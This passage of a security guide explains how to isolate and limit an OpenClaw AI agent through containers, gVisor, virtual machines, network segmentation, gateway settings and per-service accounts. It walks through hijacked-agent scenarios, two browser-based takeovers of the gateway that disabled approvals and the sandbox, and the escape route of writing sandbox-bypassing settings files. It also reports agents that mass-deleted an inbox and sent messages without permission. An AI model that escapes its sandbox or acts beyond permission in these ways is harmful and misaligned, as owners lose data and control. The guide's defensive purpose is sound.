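
gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel, called the Sentry, runs in user space, which means that it has no more direct control of the hardware than an ordinary program. When the agent runs a command that makes a system call, gVisor redirects the call to the Sentry, which does the necessary work itself. The Sentry never passes the agent's calls on to the host, although it makes some calls of its own, as gVisor's documentation explains.

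Suppose a malicious skill contains code that exploits a bug in the Linux kernel. In an ordinary container, the code can send its unusual system call straight to that kernel. Under gVisor, the call goes to a different program, which Google's engineers wrote separately and which probably doesn't have the same bug. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the project's purpose as extra defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs.

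The developers also planned for flaws in gVisor. gVisor (2019) describes a design in which components have fewer privileges the closer they are to the untrusted program. The Sentry cannot open files itself and has to request them from a separate process, the Gofer, which has no access to the host's network. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore usually need another flaw, in the Gofer or the host's kernel, to reach the owner's files.

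The Sentry has to imitate Linux, so some programs run slowly or don't work properly because they rely on features it handles slowly or lacks. It also doesn't protect shared folders or stored tokens, which a hijacked agent can use as easily as it could in an ordinary container.

### A virtual machine

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from the host. The hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer's processor time, memory and devices among simulated computers, using features built into modern processors.

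When an agent in a virtual machine opens a file, its system call goes to the virtual machine's kernel, which looks for the file on a simulated disk. This disk is typically one large file on the host, and the hypervisor's supporting software translates each read or write on the disk into a read or write within that file. The agent cannot ask the host for the owner's tax return, because the only disk it can see does not contain one.

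An attacker who exploits a kernel bug in this arrangement gains control of the virtual machine, including everything the agent stores there, but not of the host. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in a simulated device such as a disk or network card. Such flaws exist, and the developer in Illuminated Computing's account gives them as one reason for doubting that a virtual machine would be safer than his separate user account, though he says he has no intuition on the question. However, the hypervisor has the structural advantage of exposing fewer functions in which an attacker might find a bug. It has to offer the agent's machine only a few simulated devices, whereas Linux offers a program several hundred system calls.

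Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares ways of isolating Claude Code and ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. It recommends one for organisations whose security rules require the agent to have a separate kernel. It does not discuss running the agent on a separate physical computer.

### A separate physical computer

A second computer, such as a Mac mini, shares no processor, memory or kernel with the owner's laptop, so a hijacked agent can't use a hypervisor bug to get from one to the other. The agent can still reach everything on its own computer and everything that computer can contact over the network, which at home usually includes the router, printers, network storage and the owner's laptop.

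One contributor to *Advice for local sandboxing*, a discussion among users of the Julia programming language, considers it "a bit of a risk" even to share a private network with an unrestricted coding agent. He runs his agents on a rented server and gave them their own email and GitHub accounts. They can contact him only through a Telegram chat.

To break this boundary, an attacker needs a flaw in another device on the network, a password that works on both computers, or a link the owner has created. Many owners create such a link when they set up the computer. If they sign in to a new Mac mini with their usual Apple account, iCloud may copy their photos, messages and saved passwords onto it. The agent's computer then contains much of the data they bought it to avoid exposing.

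If the owner has added no extra connections, the five arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What enforces the boundary | Still shared with the owner | Within a hijacked agent's reach | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel's permissions | Kernel, programs, network, files open to all users | Its own files, files open to all users, services on the computer | A privilege-escalation bug |
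| Container | The kernel's namespaces | Kernel | Files in the container, any network it can use | A kernel bug or a flaw in the container software |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor's kernel, backed by the host's | Kernel, through a narrow set of calls | The same as in a container | A flaw in gVisor, usually with a second one elsewhere |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and processor | Hardware, often the network | Everything in the virtual machine, any network it can use | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device |
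| Separate computer | Separate hardware | Often the network | Everything on that computer, other devices on its network | A flaw in another device, or a reused password |

### How settings undo isolation

Most owners add connections because an agent that cannot exchange anything with them is of little use. They usually mount a host folder, which makes it appear inside the container or virtual machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that such mounts bypass the sandbox's file system. If an owner mounts their home folder, a hijacked agent can read the documents in it without exploiting any bug.

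OpenClaw refuses some dangerous mounts, including system folders and the usual locations of SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also checks where file-system shortcuts lead, so a harmless-looking path cannot open a forbidden folder. But a list of forbidden locations doesn't cover sensitive files kept elsewhere, such as a folder of tax returns. The documentation also recommends mounting secrets as read-only unless the agent needs to change them. This stops a hijacked agent from altering an SSH key, but the agent can still copy the key and send it to an attacker.

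A folder that the agent can write to also gives an attacker a delayed way out. Illuminated Computing gives the example of Vagrant, a program for managing virtual machines. By default, Vagrant shares a project folder with the virtual machine, including the file that controls what Vagrant does on the host. An agent that edits this file can leave "a surprise" for the next time the owner runs Vagrant. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code. If a sandboxed session can write to certain settings files, it can add commands that run without the sandbox when the owner next starts the program. In both cases, the isolation works as designed until the owner's computer acts on something the agent wrote. An owner can avoid this by sharing a folder that contains only documents, and by never running anything from it.

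A shared clipboard is both convenient and risky because it lets data pass between a virtual machine and the desktop. A librarian writing in Kingsborough Library Tech's *Sandboxing* keeps Claude Code in a virtual machine with one shared folder, and was pleasantly surprised that copying and pasting to and from the desktop worked well. When the clipboard works in both directions, a program in the virtual machine may be able to read a password the owner has just copied from a password manager. Most virtualisation software lets the owner turn clipboard sharing off.

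Access to Docker can be more dangerous than a shared folder. The Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers, requires root privileges (full administrator rights) unless the owner chooses "rootless" mode, according to Docker's documentation. Other programs send it commands through a file called the Docker socket. Anyone who can use the socket can tell the daemon to start a container with the host's entire file system mounted inside. Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon* therefore treats membership of the "docker" group, which grants access to the socket, as equivalent to root access. The developer with the separate user account refused to add Claude to this group, even though running containers was the biggest annoyance in his setup. If he cannot get rootless Docker to work, he will probably give Claude one of his spare computers.

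Some owners weaken this protection when they try to add to it by running OpenClaw's gateway in a container and also switching on OpenClaw's sandbox. The sandbox needs containers of its own, which the gateway starts through the host's Docker socket. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use the same socket to control the host, so the outer container no longer protects much. Putting the gateway, the Docker daemon and the sandbox inside one virtual machine avoids the problem, because the socket then controls only that virtual machine. The June 2026 edition of OpenClaw's guide also tells owners not to mount the host's socket into the containers where agents run commands.

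Administrator rights make every boundary easier to break. IMDA tells owners not to run OpenClaw as root or under any other administrator account. If the agent runs in a separate user account, permission to run commands as root removes that boundary. Root access inside a container or virtual machine does not by itself give access to the host, but it lets an attacker use more of the functions that might contain an escape bug.

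### IMDA's warning about "Dockers or VMs"

IMDA tells owners to run OpenClaw in isolation, on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance. It warns that "basic containerisation alone (e.g. Dockers or VMs)" may not isolate the agent sufficiently, because containers share components such as the host's kernel and attackers can escape from them.

This reason applies to containers but not to an ordinary virtual machine, which has its own kernel and is not a kind of container. The warning is also somewhat inconsistent with IMDA's own recommendation of a cloud instance, since most cloud instances are virtual machines.

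Still, dismissing the warning would be a mistake. In a footnote, IMDA lists the additional safeguards it has in mind: restrictions on outgoing network traffic, limits on the agent's identity, and logging. These deal with an agent that misuses the network and accounts it already has, which no boundary around the computer prevents, but they don't make a shared kernel safer. The warning is therefore best read as advice to add these controls to any form of isolation, not as evidence that a virtual machine contains an agent as weakly as Docker does.

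### Isolating the whole runtime or only its tools

The owner also has to decide which parts of the agent go inside the boundary. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox covers only the tools. Once the owner turns it on, the agent's commands and file operations run in a container, while the gateway stays on the host. The container has no network connection by default. It has its own working folder and does not inherit the gateway's environment variables, which often hold programs' keys.

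The credentials therefore stay with the gateway, outside the container, and a command that a hijacked agent runs inside cannot read them directly. The agent can still use them indirectly by asking for any tool the owner allows to run outside, such as one that sends messages. The protection also depends on two settings. The "non-main" mode, which the short example configuration in OpenClaw's guide uses, leaves the owner's main session on the host and sandboxes only the others. If the agent reads a malicious email in the main session, the sandbox has no effect on what happens next. The "elevated" option runs commands outside the sandbox even when the session is inside, as OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs Tool Policy vs Elevated* explains.

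A flaw in the gateway is a bigger problem for this arrangement, because the gateway runs on the owner's computer with his account's privileges. Suwansathit and colleagues found that 121 of the 470 advisories concerned the gateway's network interface, about three times as many as concerned the container boundary. Seven of those 121 were critical. Researchers may have looked harder at the gateway, so the numbers don't measure the danger precisely. But they are a good reason to put a boundary around the gateway too, especially since attackers can try to reach it over a network.

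The owner can instead put the whole runtime, including its memory, skills and credentials, in a virtual machine or on a separate computer. A flaw in the gateway then exposes only that machine. But the credentials are on the same machine as the agent, so a hijacked agent that can run commands may be able to read the files that contain them.

Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. The built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands the agent runs, but the file-editing tools and the helper programs that connect Claude to other services still run directly on the host. Anthropic considers this insufficient for fully unattended work. If an agent acts without asking permission, Anthropic tells owners to run the entire process in a container, a virtual machine or a stricter sandbox of its own, which is also suitable advice for an always-on agent.

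Virtual machines and containers can also be combined. Bilrost's *Docker Sandbox*, the guide to a personal project, describes running OpenClaw in a virtual machine with two containers inside it. Most tools run in a container with no network, while the tools for web searches and GitHub run in another that can reach the internet. The gateway handles contact with the language model, so the tools do not need the model's key. A command in the offline container would have to escape both the container and the virtual machine to reach the owner's computer.

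Some companies keep the credentials outside the machine that runs the agent. Docker (2026) can run OpenClaw in a micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine, and adds the keys to the agent's requests only after the requests leave it. Docker reasonably claims that the agent therefore cannot leak the keys. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate program likewise holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues credentials with narrower permissions inside it. A hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through either system, but an attacker cannot steal the original key and use it after the owner shuts the agent down.

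### Brendan Long's workstation

In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (2026), the programmer Brendan Long describes a computer that combines several of these methods. He runs Claude Code through his own software, which disables all permission prompts, and he finished moving his agents into a virtual machine on 9 November 2026.

Long worries that Claude will make a mistake, such as mistyping a command and deleting every file, or that it will install malware. He is not very worried that it will do something dangerous on purpose. He thinks malware would most likely arrive through a supply-chain attack, in which criminals tamper with a software package that other people install. His biggest fear is that an attacker will use a kernel bug to get into his own user account, record his keystrokes and steal the contents of his password manager.

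An attacker who controlled one of Long's agents would have to get through several layers to do that:

1. The agent works in an account without root access inside the virtual machine. Long keeps a separate administrator account there that the agents cannot reach, because an attacker with root inside the machine would find it much easier to escape. The agents need containers for testing, so he gave them Podman, an alternative to Docker, in its rootless mode.
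2. The virtual machine runs on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The process on the host that simulates its devices has no special privileges, and a Linux security feature called AppArmor restricts it further. An attacker who escaped through a simulated disk would control only this restricted process.
3. From there, the attacker would still need another flaw to take over Long's account or the host's kernel. Long installs kernel fixes without waiting for a restart, which shortens the time that an attacker has to exploit a known bug. He has also blocked the parts of the kernel that he does not use.

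The agents need the graphics processor for machine learning, but Long could not assign it to the virtual machine without losing the use of his desktop screen. Graphics drivers also give programs fairly direct access to the hardware. He therefore set up a separate container under gVisor, and the agents send jobs to it over a single permitted connection. gVisor lets through only approved kinds of calls to the graphics driver. Long acknowledges that this protection is imperfect, because an approved call may have a bug that an attacker could still exploit on the host.

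He separates a text-to-speech service on the same computer even more strictly. The program that accepts requests from the internet cannot access the graphics processor. A second program has that access and produces the speech. It has no network connection and receives only lists of numbers that represent sounds, so malicious text sent to the service cannot reach it.

Long deliberately does not try to isolate the API keys from the agents. Claude needs many of them for its work, and they are stored in the virtual machine with the agents. He has restricted the keys as far as he can and capped what they can spend, because Claude "doesn't understand the value of money". He does not set out to prevent prompt injection, although much of his work would also limit the damage it could do. If an agent obeyed hidden instructions on a web page, the attacker would still have no easy way to reach the password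 manager. But the virtual machine's firewall lets the agents contact any address on the internet, so the attacker could have the keys sent to him immediately and use them within Long's limits.

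## Should the agent run on a computer at home or on a rented server?

Brendan Long runs his agents on the same physical computer as the rest of his work. An owner who wants more separation can set aside a second computer at home or rent a virtual private server (VPS), a virtual machine in a hosting company's data centre. A VPS keeps the agent away from the owner's other devices and is usually the better choice for someone who can keep the agent's control interface closed to the public. Mistakes are less likely to expose an agent on a home machine, because a home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet.

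### Costs and practical differences

OpenClaw needs little computing power when the language model runs on another company's machines. The prices below are from TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw*, as it stood in March 2026. Each three-year total is the purchase price plus 36 months of electricity or rent. The totals exclude the model provider's fees, which don't depend on where the agent runs.

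| Option | To buy | Per month | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini M4, 16 GB of memory | $599 | $1–2 | $635–671 |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB, board only | about $80 | about $1 | about $116 |
| VPS from Hostinger, 8 GB | – | $6.99 | about $252 |
| VPS from DigitalOcean, 2 GB | – | about $12 | about $432 |

At these prices, a new Mac mini would take about nine years to become cheaper than the Hostinger plan. A Raspberry Pi, a small bare circuit board, would take a little over a year, or longer with a case, a power supply and a solid-state drive. An old laptop costs nothing, but the owner should erase it and reinstall the operating system first, since it probably still holds his documents and saved passwords.

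An agent at home stops when the power or internet connection fails, and macOS updates sometimes restart the computer, according to TechRadar. After a restart, an encrypted Mac usually won't start the agent until somebody types a password, but a burglar who steals an unencrypted computer also gets the agent's tokens. A data centre has backup power and guards, but anyone who rents a VPS has to trust the hosting company, whose staff could technically read the server's disk.

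The owner may also need to stop the agent remotely. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that when Meta's director of AI safety saw her OpenClaw agent start mass-deleting her inbox, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The owner of a VPS can switch it off from the hosting company's website. An owner at home needs to set up a remote off switch in advance, such as a power socket he can control from his phone.

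Hosting companies also offer snapshots, which are copies of a server's whole disk at one moment. At home, the owner needs a backup drive, or he can run the agent in a virtual machine and copy that. Either kind of copy helps him rebuild the agent after a break-in, provided he made it beforehand.

Some owners choose a computer at home because they need a particular feature. OpenClaw can use iMessage only on a Mac, and running a capable language model locally takes more memory than a cheap VPS has. Some websites block visitors from data-centre addresses. Owners who buy a Mac for iMessage still shouldn't sign in with their usual Apple account, for the reason given earlier. OpenClaw's security documentation gives the same advice to companies whose staff share an agent.

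### Other devices on the home network

On a home network, a hijacked agent might open a network drive that has no password or try the factory password on the router's settings page. If that password works, the attacker can change how the router looks up website names to send the household's other devices to the wrong servers.

Security engineers call this spread from one machine to the next "lateral movement". SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* recommends that organisations divide their networks into segments to prevent it. Most households can do this with a guest network, a second Wi-Fi network whose devices can reach the internet but not the main network.

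On many routers, the guest network is Wi-Fi only, so a Mac mini connected by cable stays on the main network. Some routers also have a setting that lets guests reach local devices. The owner can check for both problems by trying to open a shared folder on his laptop from the agent's computer.

A VLAN (virtual local area network) also works for wired connections and allows finer rules. The router or switch labels traffic with a network number and treats each number as a separate network, even when they share a cable. The owner then writes firewall rules for traffic between these networks. A sensible set lets the laptop start connections to the agent's computer, and lets the agent's computer start connections to the internet but not to other devices in the house. The rules are necessary because a router without them may pass traffic from one VLAN to another. Many routers from internet providers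 do not support VLANs, but for most owners a guest network achieves nearly as much.

### Public addresses, hosting accounts and metadata

A VPS has no household devices nearby, and a hypervisor separates it from other customers' servers. But it usually has a public address, which anyone on the internet can try to contact, and attackers routinely do. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026, SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data from decoy servers, recorded 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI services. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites a larger figure from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. A port is a numbered entrance to a computer's network services, and 18789 is OpenClaw's default. Other programs use it too, so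 not all of the addresses were looking for OpenClaw.

A firewall can make most of these probes harmless by rejecting every incoming connection the owner does not need. Hosting companies usually offer one that runs outside the server, which is safer because a hijacked agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall on the server itself.

Anyone who logs in to the owner's account with the hosting company can typically reset the server's administrator password, open a console, copy the whole disk, change the firewall and delete the backups. They can also rent more servers at the owner's expense. None of this requires a flaw in OpenClaw or in the server. The account therefore needs its own password and two-factor authentication, and the owner should never store a token for it on the agent's server. The owner also shouldn't register the account under an email address whose inbox the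 agent can read, because a hijacked agent could request a password reset and use the emailed link.

A less obvious risk is the metadata service that many cloud companies run. A program on the server can contact it at a fixed internal address to learn details such as the server's name and region. The service may also return the start-up script that the owner supplied when he rented the server, including any password he wrote in it. On the large clouds, it may return temporary credentials too. For example, the owner might give the server permission to read his stored files so that a backup program can work without a password. Any other process on the server, including a command that a hijacked agent runs, can then request the same credentials from the metadata service.

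Some clouds now require a program to fetch a session token before it can read anything else from the metadata service. This helps against an attacker who can only make the server open a chosen address, but not against one who can run commands. The surest remedy is to give the agent's server no cloud permissions and to keep secrets out of its start-up script. The owner can also block the agent's access to the metadata address. A basic VPS is cheaper and has the advantage that it usually has no such permissions.

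### Reaching the control interface safely

Whoever commands the gateway commands the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes it over gains access to every component it connects. The owner decides who can reach it mainly through the "bind" setting, which determines where the gateway listens for connections. João Cruz of the security company Bitsight, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes the main options:

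- **Loopback.** The gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same computer, through an internal address that networks cannot reach.
- **LAN.** The gateway listens on all of the computer's network connections. At home, this normally means the other devices in the house. On a VPS, the same option includes the public address, so it opens the gateway to the whole internet unless a firewall intervenes.
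- **Tailscale.** The gateway accepts connections through Tailscale, a service that links the owner's devices in an encrypted private network.

SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* claims that OpenClaw listens on all network connections by default, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the security company Oasis Security and OpenClaw's maintainers all describe the default as local only. SecurityScorecard may have looked at installations that a hosting template or container had already opened to outside connections. For instance, TechRadar reports that the hosting service Railway puts the gateway on the public internet by default. Docker also publishes a container's port on every network connection unless the owner specifies a narrower address.

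Other owners open the gateway deliberately. Cruz describes someone who wants to reach his agent from anywhere, so he chooses the LAN option, gets an error message, and looks for a way around it. He can turn on a setting that removes the check on which device is connecting, or use a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to the gateway. The gateway could then treat a stranger's connection as coming from its own computer, because the proxy was on that computer. According to OpenClaw's documentation, owners should now list their proxies in the configuration. The gateway no longer treats connections through unlisted proxies as local.

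A password or token is the next line of defence, but Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" for either. The owner should use a long random token and store it in a password manager.

To reach the control panel from elsewhere, an owner can use an SSH tunnel, which Censys notes is the method in OpenClaw's documentation. His laptop opens an encrypted connection to the agent's computer and forwards one of its own ports through it. He opens the panel at a local address on the laptop, and the gateway, still bound to loopback, receives the request as though it came from the agent's computer. Only the SSH port has to be open to the internet, and the SSH server should accept keys instead of passwords.

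With Tailscale, the firewall can usually block even that port. But a new Tailscale network typically lets every device contact every other one, so a hijacked agent may be able to reach the owner's laptop even from a home guest network or a VPS, which would otherwise keep the two separate. The owner should change the network's access rules so that only his own devices can start connections. He should also avoid confusing Tailscale's "Serve", which stays within the private network, with "Funnel", which publishes a service to the internet. OpenClaw's built-in security audit flags Funnel and LAN binding, and the maintainers say to fix public exposure immediately.

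Many owners don't need any of this from day to day because they command the agent through a chat app. With Telegram, for example, the runtime can collect messages over connections it starts itself. Railway's instructions therefore recommend removing the public address after setup if the owner uses only chat channels.

### How many gateways are open to the internet?

Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw gateways in early 2026. Their programs contact one address after another and check the replies for a distinctive feature of the gateway, such as the title or icon of its control panel. Cruz, Censys and SecurityScorecard published counts, as did the security company Hunt.io in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). CyberDesserts later searched Censys's database again. The best-known total also came from SecurityScorecard. Constantinescu (2026) reported it in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI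 agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, three days after the company's first figures.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Cruz | Routine scan of many ports, added up | almost 1,000 |
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Page title, any port | about 17,500 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, added up | over 30,000 |
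| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Page title | 24,034 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icon | 40,214 |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard, via Constantinescu | Not explained | over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Software fingerprint, four ports | 63,070 |

Much of the range comes from counts being made on different dates. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January, when the project became famous.

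The scans also differed in what they searched for and how they counted it. Cruz's daily scans covered only port 18789, but *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found more than half of its instances on other ports, mostly the standard ones for websites. The Censys search looked for the project's two earlier names in page titles, so it would have missed gateways whose titles already used the name OpenClaw. Cruz's total of 30,000 includes every distinct instance seen on any of thirteen days, including any that had since gone offline.

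A count of instances can also exceed the number of computers, because one server may answer on several ports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses.

Most of the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 within a day probably came from searching by icon, although SecurityScorecard presents it as growth. In the second search, 23,505 instances displayed a control panel with one of the known titles, about as many as in the first. *Beyond the Hype* does not explain how the total later reached 135,000. Constantinescu calls that a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day, and new installations can hardly account for it. Of all the figures in the table, 135,000 is the weakest evidence of how many people had left an agent open.

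CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent in six weeks. Some owners surely did close their gateways after the publicity, but CyberDesserts searched only four ports, so the size of the fall is uncertain. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, repeats a count of about 500,000 from late March without giving a method. That is eight times what CyberDesserts found in the same period. The counts support an estimate of tens of thousands of reachable gateways in February and March, but little more precision. They also predate OpenClaw 2.0.

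Censys found that most reachable gateways still required a token, so a stranger who finds one can't necessarily command it. But some older versions could run without authentication, and a token may be as weak as Cruz's single letter. SecurityScorecard flagged about 35 per cent of deployments as vulnerable to attackers running commands on them. It appears to have inferred this largely from software versions, since breaking in to check would be illegal.

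In a sample of 2,500 addresses where scans had found exposed agents, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 98.6 per cent at hosting and cloud companies and only 20 addresses on the networks of ordinary internet providers. A home router hides a careless setting from scanners, while a VPS has no such protection unless its owner sets up a firewall, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people who rent servers are more careless than people who run agents at home.

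### Web pages that took over local agents

Binding the gateway to loopback keeps strangers from connecting to it directly. In February 2026, researchers published two attacks that got around this by using the owner's browser, which can reach the gateway because it runs on the same computer.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) described the earlier one on 1 February. The owner only had to visit a malicious web page. The page tricked OpenClaw's control panel into sending the owner's token to the attacker, then connected to the gateway from inside the owner's browser and logged in with the token. From there it could turn off the approval prompts and the sandbox and run any command on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that the attack worked on gateways that listened only on loopback. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version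 2026.1.29, shortly before the details became public.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed the second attack, ClawJacked, on 26 February. It used a different flaw. A page in the owner's browser could connect to the gateway and keep guessing its password, because OpenClaw did not limit wrong guesses from the computer it ran on. After a correct guess, the gateway accepted the page as a trusted device without asking the owner. The attacker could then give the agent orders, read its past conversations and run commands on any connected device that allowed them.

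*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) reports that the researchers made over 300 password guesses a second. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute. Guessing a random token of twenty letters and digits would take longer than the age of the universe, so owners who used one were safe from this attack. They were not safe from the earlier attack, which stole the token.

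The maintainers rated ClawJacked as high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway limits failed logins from web pages, even those open on the gateway's own computer. Oasis Security and depthfirst both sell security products, and neither reports that criminals used the attack it found. But each built a working demonstration, and the maintainers accepted both findings.

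Luz found that, at the time, Safari blocked secure web pages from opening this kind of connection to the local computer. Chrome and Edge allowed it without a prompt, and Firefox blocked it only in its strict privacy mode. Attackers may therefore be able to use the same route to exploit the next flaw in a program that trusts local connections.

It is safer not to browse the web on the computer that runs the agent. If the agent runs on a dedicated machine or a VPS, a malicious page open on the owner's laptop can't reach the gateway through the laptop's local address, because the gateway isn't running there. This advantage doesn't depend on which files are on the disk.

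The agent's own browser is harder to deal with, because the agent's work involves opening strangers' pages. If the browser runs alongside the gateway, a page could attempt an attack like ClawJacked without having to manipulate the model. Installing updates promptly and using a long random token reduce the risk. The owner can also put the browser in a separate container or virtual machine that cannot reach the gateway's port.

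An SSH tunnel brings the danger back to the laptop while it is open, because it gives the remote gateway a local address there that any page in the laptop's browser can try to connect to. To the gateway, such a connection appears to come from its own machine. The owner should therefore open the tunnel only to use the control panel, and close it before browsing the web again.

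## Why give the agent its own account for each service?

A separate machine protects the files on the owner's laptop, but not his email, calendar and code, which are stored on other companies' servers and can be accessed from any computer with the right credentials. An agent with his email password can still read his mail from a rented server. If the agent has its own account for each service, it can reach only what the owner has shared with those accounts, even if it is hijacked.

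OpenClaw's users often give each other similar advice. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts and extracted 543 security suggestions from the comments on 162 of them. Limiting what the agent can access was the most common type of suggestion, at 27 per cent, and handling credentials carefully made up another 10 per cent. These figures don't measure how well the advice works.

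### Passwords, tokens and separate accounts

The simplest way to grant access is to give the agent the owner's password, or a browser where the owner is already logged in. The service then cannot distinguish the agent from the owner. The agent can read everything, and on many sites it can also change the security settings. Two-factor authentication offers little protection because the owner has already completed it.

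A token gives the agent narrower access to the owner's account than the password would. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use an account on another service. The owner logs in on the service's own site, which lists the permissions (scopes) the program wants. If he agrees, the program receives an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. The program never receives the password. The service refuses any request outside the scopes, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

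An agent with its own account starts with no access to the owner's data, and the owner shares selected items with it, such as one calendar. The agent normally still uses a token to reach this account, so it can access only what both the account and the token allow.

| | Owner's password or session | Token on the owner's account | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it exposes | Everything, often including security settings | Everything of the kinds named in the scopes | What the owner has shared, plus the agent's own data |
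| Whose name is in the service's log | The owner's | The owner's, sometimes with the program's name | The agent's |
| How to revoke it | Change the password and end every session | Revoke the token | Stop sharing, or close the account |

Logging the agent's actions under its own account helps because a hijacked agent's requests look much like its normal ones. If the log mixes the owner's actions with the agent's, the owner has to remember whether he opened a certain document on Tuesday. With separate accounts, he only has to ask whether the agent had any reason to open it.

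### Calendars

Moving the supplier's delivery from Thursday to Friday requires permission to edit only one calendar. Google has a scope for seeing only when someone is free or busy, another for reading events, and another for editing events on all of the owner's own calendars. None of these can be limited to one existing calendar, so a token that can move the delivery can also read and delete the owner's medical appointments.

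Another scope covers only calendars that the program itself created. The agent could record deliveries in such a calendar, and the owner could view it alongside his others. He can get the same result by giving the agent its own Google account and sharing one calendar with it.

The owner can't always choose the scope, because the connector's developer decides what to request. Cronofy has a calendar connector that requests only the user's basic profile, list of calendars and free/busy times. CData acknowledges that its Google Calendar connector offers only the full scope, even though Google provides read-only ones. Using an account with access to only one calendar limits the damage from either connector.

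### Code hosting

GitHub's older "classic" tokens, with the usual scope for working with code, can access every private repository that the user can, and GitHub (2022) describes that access as lasting "in perpetuity". GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens that year as an alternative. They have more than 50 permissions, and the owner can set each one to no access, read, or read and write. The owner can also limit a token to chosen repositories (GitHub, *Managing your personal access tokens*).

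One Reddit user quoted by Akhond and colleagues suggests a GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else can review before merging them into the project. This is a good goal, but a token alone doesn't quite achieve it, because the agent must first put its new code on a branch, a parallel version of the project. Doing so in the same repository requires permission to write to its contents, and that permission also covers the main branch unless the owner has protected it. In *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR*, GitHub user mhemmings found that a token needed the same permission to set a pull request to merge automatically, which seemed "excessive" to him.

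The owner can limit the agent to proposing changes by protecting the main branch and requiring an approving review. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, only an administrator can merge into a protected branch without that review or change the protection rules. An account with only the write role also cannot push to the protected branch. The owner is usually an administrator of his own repositories, so a token on his account may let the agent bypass the rules. Giving the agent its own account with only the write role prevents this.

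An account with the write role can still approve other people's pull requests, so an attacker could submit malicious code and have the hijacked agent approve and merge it. The owner can prevent this by requiring his own approval through GitHub's "code owners" setting.

Fine-grained tokens also can't be used to contribute to a repository where the account is an outside collaborator, so an agent in that position may need a classic token. The account's own access limits the risk, because a token never gives more access than its account has. If the agent's account has been invited to only one private repository, that is the only private repository a classic token can open. A broad token on an account with little access can therefore be safer than a narrower token on an account with access to everything.

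### Messaging

Telegram has a type of account for programs, called a bot. A bot has its own name and token, and it cannot read the owner's private conversations with other people. Separation is harder on WhatsApp, because OpenClaw connects to an ordinary WhatsApp account as an additional device. If the owner links his own number, the agent can read his chats and write to his contacts as him. OpenClaw's security guide therefore has a section on using separate numbers for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram.

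A Reddit user in the study by Akhond and colleagues had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram on his own PC, and complained that it began sending messages on his Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. The researchers did not verify such reports, but nothing in his setup would have prevented this. An agent with its own account can still send an embarrassing message, but the recipient sees that the owner didn't write it.

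### Payments

A card number has no scopes, so anyone who has it, the expiry date and the security code can try to spend up to the card's limit. A shop account with a saved card may not require those details. IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions. If an agent does handle payments, IMDA wants a person to approve each one through a control in the system, not just an instruction in the prompt, which the agent may "forget".

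In *You Want to Try OpenClaw. Here's How to Not Wreck Yourself*, the security consultant Lora Vaughn (2026) also tells readers to avoid linking financial accounts. The agent can fill the shopping basket and leave the owner to pay. If the agent has to pay, a $50 prepaid card limits the loss to about $50, provided the card can't be overdrawn or topped up automatically. The agent should also have its own shop account, because the owner's may contain saved cards, a home address and order history.

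### Email

Google offers more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. These are the most relevant to an agent:

| Gmail scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, such as the sender and subject, but not the body |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it permanently at once |
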